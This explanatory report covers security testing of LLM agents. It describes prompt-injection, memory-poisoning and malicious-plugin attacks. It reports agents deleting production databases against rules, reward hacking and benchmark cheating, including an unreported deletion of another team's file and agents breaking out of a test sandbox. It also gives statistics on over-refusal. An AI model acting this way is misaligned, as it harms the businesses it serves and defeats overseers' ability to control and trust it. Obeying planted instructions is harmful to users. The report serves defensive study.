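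SearchLeak, another 2026 attack on Copilot, had already used Bing to send out stolen data. The security company Varonis found it. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* says that the victim had to click a link and that Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

In both products, researchers inserted malicious instructions by the same route as before and found a new way to extract data. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed by repairing its link filter, which blocks that method of extraction but does not stop an agent from following instructions in a web form. Cato's researchers complain that Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and benefits from that message, but three new attacks on the same Microsoft product support it.

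### Excessive access

How much an attacker can steal depends on what the application can read. If the retailer's order lookup accepts any order number, a customer might persuade the agent to open a stranger's order. Limiting the lookup to the logged-in customer's own orders prevents this. An ordinary access review can easily miss the weakness, because the agent needs to see many customers' orders over a working day. Document search has a similar weakness when it runs with the application's broad permissions rather than those of the person asking.

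Reviewing each agent separately can also make a system look safer than it is if the agents can ask one another for help. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that looks for risky settings in business software, planted instructions in a support ticket on the ServiceNow platform. The agent that read the ticket had a simple job, but it called on other agents that could read customer records and send email. Together they carried out the planted request for data from someone else's ticket. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow considered this the intended design. ServiceNow updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. Costello says only human approval would fix the problem, and concedes that it would undercut the automation.

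Some attacks exploit how an agent identifies the person giving it orders. AppOmni also found a flaw called BodySnatcher, which let external messaging tools identify a user to a CRM agent by an email address and a shared key that never changed. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* explains that an attacker with the key and a supervisor's address could give the agent orders as that supervisor, without a password or second-factor code. A prompt injection filter would probably not help, since the attacker can type the same orders a real supervisor might.

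### Poisoned memory

Some agents save facts for use in later conversations, such as how a customer likes to receive deliveries. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction in this memory. An email from the attacker might lead the retailer's agent to note that a certain customer never has to return damaged goods. Weeks later, the agent reads the note and pays a refund. An employee who reviews the refund conversation finds nothing suspicious, because the attack happened in an earlier one.

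Short tests miss memory poisoning. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that testing an assistant in a single session reveals little about how it will behave after it has accumulated weeks of memory.

Kasabji contrasts memory poisoning, which persists across conversations, with ordinary prompt injection, whose effect typically ends with the conversation. However, a planted email or CRM record also stays in place and can mislead the agent again. An email at least shows who sent it, while a memory that the agent wrote may look like its own conclusion unless the application also stores where the information came from.

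Researchers at Radware, a security company, demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes one version of their ZombieAgent attack, in which malicious text led ChatGPT to store a lasting command in its memory. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025, though Radware did not detail how. Kasabji says most examples of memory poisoning so far come from researchers, so companies still have time to prepare.

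### Tools and instructions from outside suppliers

Agents often use tools that other companies or volunteers provide. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that saves developers from writing separate code for each one. The programs that offer the tools are called MCP servers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes thousands of servers contributed by the community. Agents can also load "skills", which are written instructions for particular tasks.

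The supplier controls the text that the LLM reads, whether that is the tool's description, its responses or the skill itself. Any of this text can contain an attack that makes the agent do damage with its own permissions. The supplier's code can be harmless, so a code scanner may find nothing. Help Net Security explains that logs are more helpful for MCP tools than for skills because they record each call and response. With a skill, the security team can see the file load and an email go out later, but can only guess whether the skill caused the email.

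A single MCP server can also supply all three conditions for data theft. Noma Security, which sells security for agents, examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Of the servers that could communicate externally, half also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data.

The largest recent study is by Ox Security, another vendor, which analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and published its findings that November. The components included JavaScript and Python packages, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 percent of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16 percent ran code during installation or loading. Of the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, zero percent ran code during installation or loading,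 and 44 percent contained instructions to send data out.

These percentages are shares of the flagged components only, so they do not show how common malicious servers or skills are overall. For example, if Ox had flagged 1,000 of 50,000 servers, 22 percent of the flagged servers would be 220, or 0.44 percent of all servers. The percentages do suggest that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss a substantial part of what Ox considers suspicious.

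Checks on the supplier have limits too. Ox could identify a source owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of JavaScript packages. Sixty-seven percent of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer cannot verify the code. Comparing versions of a server would have missed most of the malicious ones, because 82 percent were already malicious when Ox first observed them.

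In other cases the component changes after a company has approved it. Developers try to prevent this by "pinning" a plugin, which means recording a fingerprint of the approved version and accepting no other. The security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that an attacker could get past this check in four major coding agents and replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one. Earlier in 2026, AIR had built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The company says the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

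Human approval can fail in a similar way. Ox tested the coding agent Claude Code, running an old model, with a malicious MCP server that first requested access to a harmless file. After the user chose "always allow", the server obtained a file of secrets without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

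### What the OWASP lists add

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a list of the top ten risks for LLM applications and another for agentic applications. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 LLM list. The attack routes above also match that list's entries on sensitive information, supply chains and excessive agency, and the agentic list's entries on memory, identity and communication between agents.

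Both lists cover risks beyond the routes above, so a retailer that tested only those routes might miss an attacker who floods its agent with long requests to run up the retailer's bill, or one who tampers with the data used to train its model. The agentic list also covers errors that spread from one agent to another, and people who trust an agent too much.

The entries are less useful for counting attacks, because one attack can fall under several. Ravia places EchoLeak in three of OWASP's classes, while Reddy and Gujral match its steps to at least five. A company could therefore mark prompt injection as covered after testing its email filter and still have the image-loading flaw that EchoLeak used to extract data.

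### Attacks seen in use

EchoLeak, SalesBleed, ReLeak and the attacks on Gemini and ServiceNow are all researchers' demonstrations. Reports sometimes don't distinguish such demonstrations from real attacks. For example, Help Net Security lists ForcedLeak among combinations "seen in the wild", although Noma's researchers found it and reported it to Salesforce.

Attackers have already used the supplier route. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's August 2026 finding that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims may be lower because one person can download a skill several times and some copies may have been harmless when installed. Help Net Security describes another case, in which an attacker inserted instructions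 into Amazon's Q coding extension to wipe users' files and cloud resources.

A legitimate supplier can also inject prompts. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The connection had a valid security certificate, which proves where a response came from but not that its contents are safe to follow. Alibaba called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. The developer did not disclose any of this information, and there is no evidence that any agent returned it.

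Attackers have also obtained customer data by more conventional means, without deceiving an LLM. In June 2026, an attacker broke into Klue, a market intelligence company, and reached Salesforce data belonging to its customers, including the security companies Huntress and Tanium. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, attributes this to an attack on OAuth, the system that lets one service use another without a password. While criminals can still get CRM data this way, many may have little reason to learn prompt injection.

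Some prompt injections may also succeed without anyone noticing. EchoLeak's victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the email told Copilot not to mention it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. This is better evidence than a researcher's statement that no victims are known, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records. To make the same claim, a retailer with its own agent would need records of what the agent read, which tools it called and where its output went.

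## Harm that needs no attacker

The retailer's agent can do harm even when every email is genuine and every customer is honest. It might promise a refund that the shop's policy rules out, give dangerous advice about a faulty kettle, show one customer another's order, or take an action that nobody approved. A prompt injection filter cannot prevent these failures, because the input contains nothing malicious. They probably have many more chances to occur than attacks do, since most of the agent's conversations are ordinary.

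### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case on who pays for a chatbot's false statement. It was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this, stating that the airline did not consider requests made after the trip.

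Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An employee had estimated by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17 and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the page it had linked to. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

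Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the statement. The airline's best argument was that this reliance was unreasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers rejected it because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, and should not have to check one against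 the other.

On February 14, 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. Two addition errors in the ruling seem to have reduced the award by $20.

The case has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow, in a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024).

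The chatbot may not have been an LLM. Air Canada did not explain how it worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT came out. This makes little difference to the ruling, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply.

An LLM can make this kind of mistake in ways that are harder to find. The retailer's agent may fail to retrieve the right passage of the policy manual and fill the gap with a term common at other shops. It may also retrieve the right passage but leave out a condition when summarising it. Because its answers vary, one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct. If the agent gets a rule wrong in 1 percent of conversations, a tester who asks about it 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no mistake. If 50,000 customers then ask the same question, about 500 will get a false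 answer.

### Biased answers and disclosure to the wrong person

Discrimination is harder to notice than a false refund term, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. Suppose the agent can use its judgement on late returns, and it approves 90 percent of requests in fluent English but only 85 percent of equally good requests from people who write English as a second language. The retailer would need to compare nearly 700 requests from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Testers can look for bias more directly by sending the same request many times and changing only the customer's name or writing style.

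Offensive output is easier to recognise, though companies still have to decide what counts as offensive. A tool that helps moderators classify abusive messages may need to quote a slur that the retailer's agent should never write.

An agent can also disclose data to the wrong person while following its instructions exactly. The mock shop in *τ-bench* lets customers identify themselves by name and postal code. If a father and son share both, either could see the other's orders. The policy accepts weak proof of identity, so improving the LLM would not help.

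In other cases the agent shares more data than the task requires. CoreProse describes a Korea–Singapore study in which agents frequently leaked confidential or personal data during routine tasks, and attributes this to agents oversharing to seem helpful. This second-hand summary is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen in business, but the behaviour is plausible. For example, an agent summarising a complaint for a courier might include the customer's whole order history when the courier needs only the address.

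### Why the same answer can be safe or unsafe

Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller to give a three-year-old. In a tool for hospital nurses, the right answer is a dose based on the child's weight and the hospital's protocol. The nurse can check the dose against the child's chart, and a refusal could delay treatment.

The retailer's agent might get the same question from a parent whose child was scalded when the cracked kettle leaked. The agent has no chart, doesn't know what the child has already taken, and can't judge how serious the burn is. It should direct the parent to urgent medical help and warn them to stop using the kettle. Giving the parent the same dosing answer that was right for the nurse would be unsafe.

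The LLM's developer cannot settle this in advance, because the same model may end up in both products. Each company therefore needs a written policy for its own application, covering who the users are, which questions the application should answer and how it should handle the rest. The judge in a test needs this policy too. A judge that checks only for medical accuracy would pass the dose in both applications, and one that treats all medical advice as dangerous would fail it in both.

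### Refusing legitimate requests

A company could prevent false statements by making its agent refuse every question, but that would make the agent useless. OpenAI found a milder version of this problem in 2025 when it tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time in tests for false statements. Refusing let them avoid mistakes but made them much less useful.

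Those models are old, but unnecessary refusals still occur. In safety tests described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the LLM Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Most customers of an ordinary shop ask for nothing harmful, so the second figure matters more to the retailer. At these rates, if 10 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, Beam would refuse or redirect about 9 of them but fail to comply with about 1,850 harmless requests. The number in a real shop would probably be much lower, because the harmless requests in safety tests tend to resemble harmful ones more than customers' questions do.

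Refusals also cost money, since many of those customers will then contact an employee. False alarms from filters have the same effect. A refusal can be dangerous too. If the agent tells the parent of the scalded child only that it cannot discuss medical matters, it avoids giving bad advice but fails to send them to someone who can help.

Some public tests now measure both kinds of failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes a safety index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that includes harmful and legitimate requests, so developers can check whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful.

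### An agent that deleted a company's database

An agent with tools can do damage directly, before anyone reads or relies on its answer. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the entire production database and its backups on April 24, 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

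Chandler (2026) explains in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But it also had enough access to delete the live database, and the call that did so also removed the backups. When the LLM failed to follow the written rule, nothing else stopped the deletion.

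The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

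Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession" that it had broken its rules, but the confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. An LLM asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The record of the call and the list of the agent's permissions are more informative.

Fortune (2025) reports a similar incident in July 2025, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent evidently could still make them. Both accounts come mainly from the customers' posts on social media, and neither mentions an attacker.

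### How often agents cheat

Agents may also exceed their task because a shortcut achieves the stated goal more easily than doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test's isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring program. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, because there were over a thousand very long transcripts. Agents also take shortcuts in more ordinary work, though a refund agent is unlikely to do anything this dramatic.

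The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
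| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Because this freed up the space, a check of available storage alone would have counted the run as a success.

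The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

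A company cannot treat its model's score as the failure rate of its own application, because the score is an average across scenarios. For example, if there are 25 scenarios, a model that cheats in every run of one and never in the others scores 4 percent, the same as a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs of every scenario. If the company's task resembles that one scenario, the first model would be a much worse choice. The company's own system prompt, tools and permissions also affect what shortcuts exist and how much damage they do.

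The score also covers only cheating, so it doesn't cover an agent that misreads the refund policy by mistake or follows instructions in a planted email. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best in Gray Swan's tests, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating.

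Other tests produce very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents from seven leading models cheated in 57.1 percent of runs. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, agents tried to cheat in only 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3 percent. One explanation, from *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), is that whether agents cheat depends on the task, and how they cheat depends on the model. Its agents cheated in most runs of one task but never on a set of competition mathematics problems.

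Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 percent, followed by the next best model at 39 percent. Gray Swan's test ranks four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5, though the two tests may not have included the same OpenAI models.

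Written instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes work. But in *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they recognised as invalid. *OWE-Bench* instead used a technical control, a scoring program with its own clean copy of the code, and no attempt to tamper with the scoring raised an agent's score.

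## Why code scanning and patching are not enough, and what a new method must do

Software companies usually handle a security flaw by scanning the code, reproducing the flaw, writing a patch and confirming that it works. This routine still catches ordinary flaws in a generative AI application, but it works poorly on failures that come from the LLM itself. Those failures aren't caused by a faulty line of code, appear only some of the time, and can return after a fix if the supplier changes the model.

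### The usual cycle

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case where the routine worked. Microsoft's red team tested a generative AI application that processed videos and found that it ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester can confirm a fix like this by uploading the same file again.

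The flaw had a known location, the file triggered it reliably, and one update removed the cause. AI has made searching for such flaws much more effective. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also sells a product that scans a company's code, monitors it for changes and tracks whether developers fix the flaws it finds. A retailer that used it would probably have fewer ordinary flaws in its refund agent, but an attacker could still manipulate the agent with a planted email.

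### Where each step fails

A scan of the refund agent's code might reveal that the refund function lacks a permission check, but not that the LLM sometimes follows instructions in an email. The code that fetches the email and passes it to the LLM works as its developers intended, and the weakness is in the model's billions of numerical weights. The usual measure of thoroughness, the share of code lines that the tests run, also no longer shows how thorough the tests are. A single refund conversation may run every line of the agent's main loop, and later conversations will run the same lines whatever the customers write.

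The failure is also harder to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a prompt has produced a harmful response, the tester still doesn't know how often it will do so, why it worked or which other prompts would work. If a planted email succeeds in 5 percent of runs, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report as a false alarm.

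Even if the developer sees the failure, they have no obvious place to patch it. They could block the email's wording, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. They could also add a warning to the system prompt, but the LLM may not follow it.

The confirmation step can then wrongly suggest that the patch worked. If the email worked 5 percent of the time before the patch, a single run afterwards has a 95 percent chance of being clean even if the patch did nothing. The developer would need 59 clean runs in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below 5 percent, and those runs would test only that one email.

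Even a real improvement may not last, because the supplier can change which model answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic published test results in which an automated attacker hid instructions in coding tasks. Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of those cases. None succeeded in the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The cybersecurity safeguard had therefore exposed users to hidden instructions by passing requests to the older model.

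The newer Claude Opus 5 shows the same effect over time. In this test, 0.56 percent of attack attempts against it succeeded in July and 2.68 percent in September, when Anthropic first included the rerouting and 57 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which had no rerouting, stayed at about 0.3 percent. A refund agent would probably trigger a cybersecurity classifier much less often than a coding agent, but the retailer would not control how often.

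Changes of this kind can mislead specialists. Gray Swan, which ran the tests, had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" to indicate that the model answered without reasoning first, but a new default setting in Anthropic's interface had switched reasoning on.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not transfer

SQL injection works when a program builds a database command from text a visitor supplies. A shop's website might join "find the orders of the customer named" to the name a visitor types in a form. An attacker types characters that end the name early, followed by a new command. The database receives one string and runs all of it, so the attacker may be able to read or change every customer's records.

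With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before anything fills the slot. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. This protects against every possible input, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and a developer can check the code for this protection.

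An LLM has no equivalent of that slot. Developers can mark untrusted text as data, train the model to give that text less authority, or try to detect attacks. But David C argues in the NCSC's December 2025 comparison that none of these methods enforces the separation between instructions and data that a database does.

The LLM also has to interpret the untrusted text to be useful. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but the refund agent must interpret an email and let it affect what happens next. "Please send the replacement to my new address" is both data and a request, and the request may be legitimate. Even if the system could perfectly separate the retailer's instructions from the customer's text, the agent would still have to decide which of the customer's requests to grant.

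People disagree about whether prompt injection is a permanent problem. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that preventing it is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a different model architecture might avoid the problem. David C says only that there may never be a complete fix. Under all three views, a company choosing a model now should assume that some attacks will succeed.

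SQL injection also shows that attacks can stay common for years even when a complete remedy exists. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they first appeared, because few websites had protected themselves. Safer defaults made them rare only after years of breaches.

### The chance of at least one failure

Small failure rates add up quickly. Let p be the chance that one attempt makes the application fail, so the chance that it does not fail is 1 − p. If k attempts are independent and each has the same p, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

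1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 percent and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. An agent that resists 99.9 percent of hostile emails will probably obey at least one of the first 1,000. After 3,000 emails, the chance rises to 95 percent.

Real tests usually produce fewer failures than the formula predicts from an average rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 2025 results for single and repeated attempts, and Anthropic gives similar figures for Opus 5 in its July 2026 coding test. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), researchers tried five malicious tasks 25 times each on an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

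| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per goal | Predicted chance of at least one success | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The gap arises because p differs between goals. Suppose that half of an attacker's goals succeed in 2 percent of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is 1 percent, for which the formula predicts success on 63 percent of goals after 100 attempts at each. The true figure is 43 percent, because repeated attempts help only with the first half. The retailer is still at risk, because an attacker can concentrate on the goals that can succeed. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, particularly since stealing a user's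 files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the retailer sends its agent n hostile emails and none of them works. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

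Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 percent.

A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, the next thousand hostile emails would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one failure. The real rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The retailer would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 80 percent, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n).

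Independence is often the weakest assumption. Anthropic reports that a stronger version of its automated attacker had no success in 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The rule gives a bound of about 0.1 percent for this result. But the requests came from only 40 scenarios, so many were similar. Anthropic's classifiers had also sent 64 percent of requests to the older model, and the remaining requests may have been easier to resist. Both problems make the true bound higher than 0.1 percent, though it is hard to know by how much.

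### Why neither calculation covers an adaptive attacker

Both calculations treat p as a fixed property of the application, although it also depends on who writes the attacks. The rule of three applies to future attacks only if they come from the same distribution as the attacks in the test, and an adaptive attacker looks for inputs outside that distribution.

In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of simulated office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time on the held-back tasks, and they also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging applications.

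Newer models still have this problem. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate against Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent of attempts. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts may get them caught. Neither rate is a good forecast of real attacks.

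Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an AI assistant that withstood about 6,000 attacks. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.05 percent for attacks of the same kind. Willison accepts that training has made models much harder to fool, but says the result does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He still advises against using an LLM where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

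### What a new method must do

Seven requirements follow from these facts.

1. Test the whole application against its own policy. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but failed on 17.8 percent of first attempts when it operated a graphical interface, so a model's score in one setting says little about another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that some failures emerge only when components interact. The test must also check what the agent does. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, an agent can answer politely while it leaks data through a tool call.

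2. Repeat each test and report the number of attempts. CAISI's 25 repetitions raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent with no change to the attacks. Repetition matters for accidental harm too. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's red team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

3. Adapt the attacks to the application's responses. A fixed list of known attacks mostly measures resistance to that list. Software can do much of this adapting, with search algorithms that propose attacks and judges that score the results.

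4. Measure coverage of situations instead of lines of code. The retailer could list six routes by which text reaches its agent and ten outcomes that its policy forbids, which makes 60 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 runs and, if all were clean, give a bound of about 1 percent for each combination. The tests also have to suit the business. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a banking chatbot's attack success rate can mislead if the test questions have nothing to do with banking.

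5. Test again after every change, including changes by the supplier. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticises red teaming as often episodic, and recommends turning each discovered failure into a test that a company can rerun on later versions.

6. Turn findings into defences, then attack the defences. A successful planted email might lead to a new filter, a training example or a stricter rule in the refund function. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that a fix can create new risks, so they prefer repeated rounds of attack and repair to a single test before launch.

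7. Limit the damage from attacks that the tests miss. No finite number of tests can bring the bound to zero, so David C puts more weight on ordinary code that restricts what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the LLM. In August 2026, the NCSC also advised companies to run agents in a sandbox, which restricts what they can communicate with, and to be able to halt them immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

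### How much established security can do

Red Hat, which sells business software and AI consulting, argues that companies do not need to invent AI security from scratch. Servers, interfaces and other conventional components often make up most of an AI system, and companies already know how to control access, vet suppliers and monitor for intrusions. Red Hat would add tests for harmful output. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, also called established security fundamentals essential after several AI models took unsanctioned actions on the internet during tests in 2026, but he added that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

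Many known attacks support this view. EchoLeak needed an approved web service that would forward data to any address, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had permission to do so. Tighter conventional controls could have stopped the damage in both cases, even if the LLMs had been just as easy to mislead.

However, these controls only prevent harm that requires an action code can block. The retailer can write a refund limit into the refund function, and the LLM cannot exceed it. But no permission setting can stop the agent from telling a customer that a recalled kettle is safe, because answering questions is its job. Access controls also don't determine how much data a useful agent should see, a balance that Sam Altman said nobody has a great answer for yet. Established security can provide most of the protection against damage, but companies also need new methods to find failures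 in what the agent says and estimate how often they happen.

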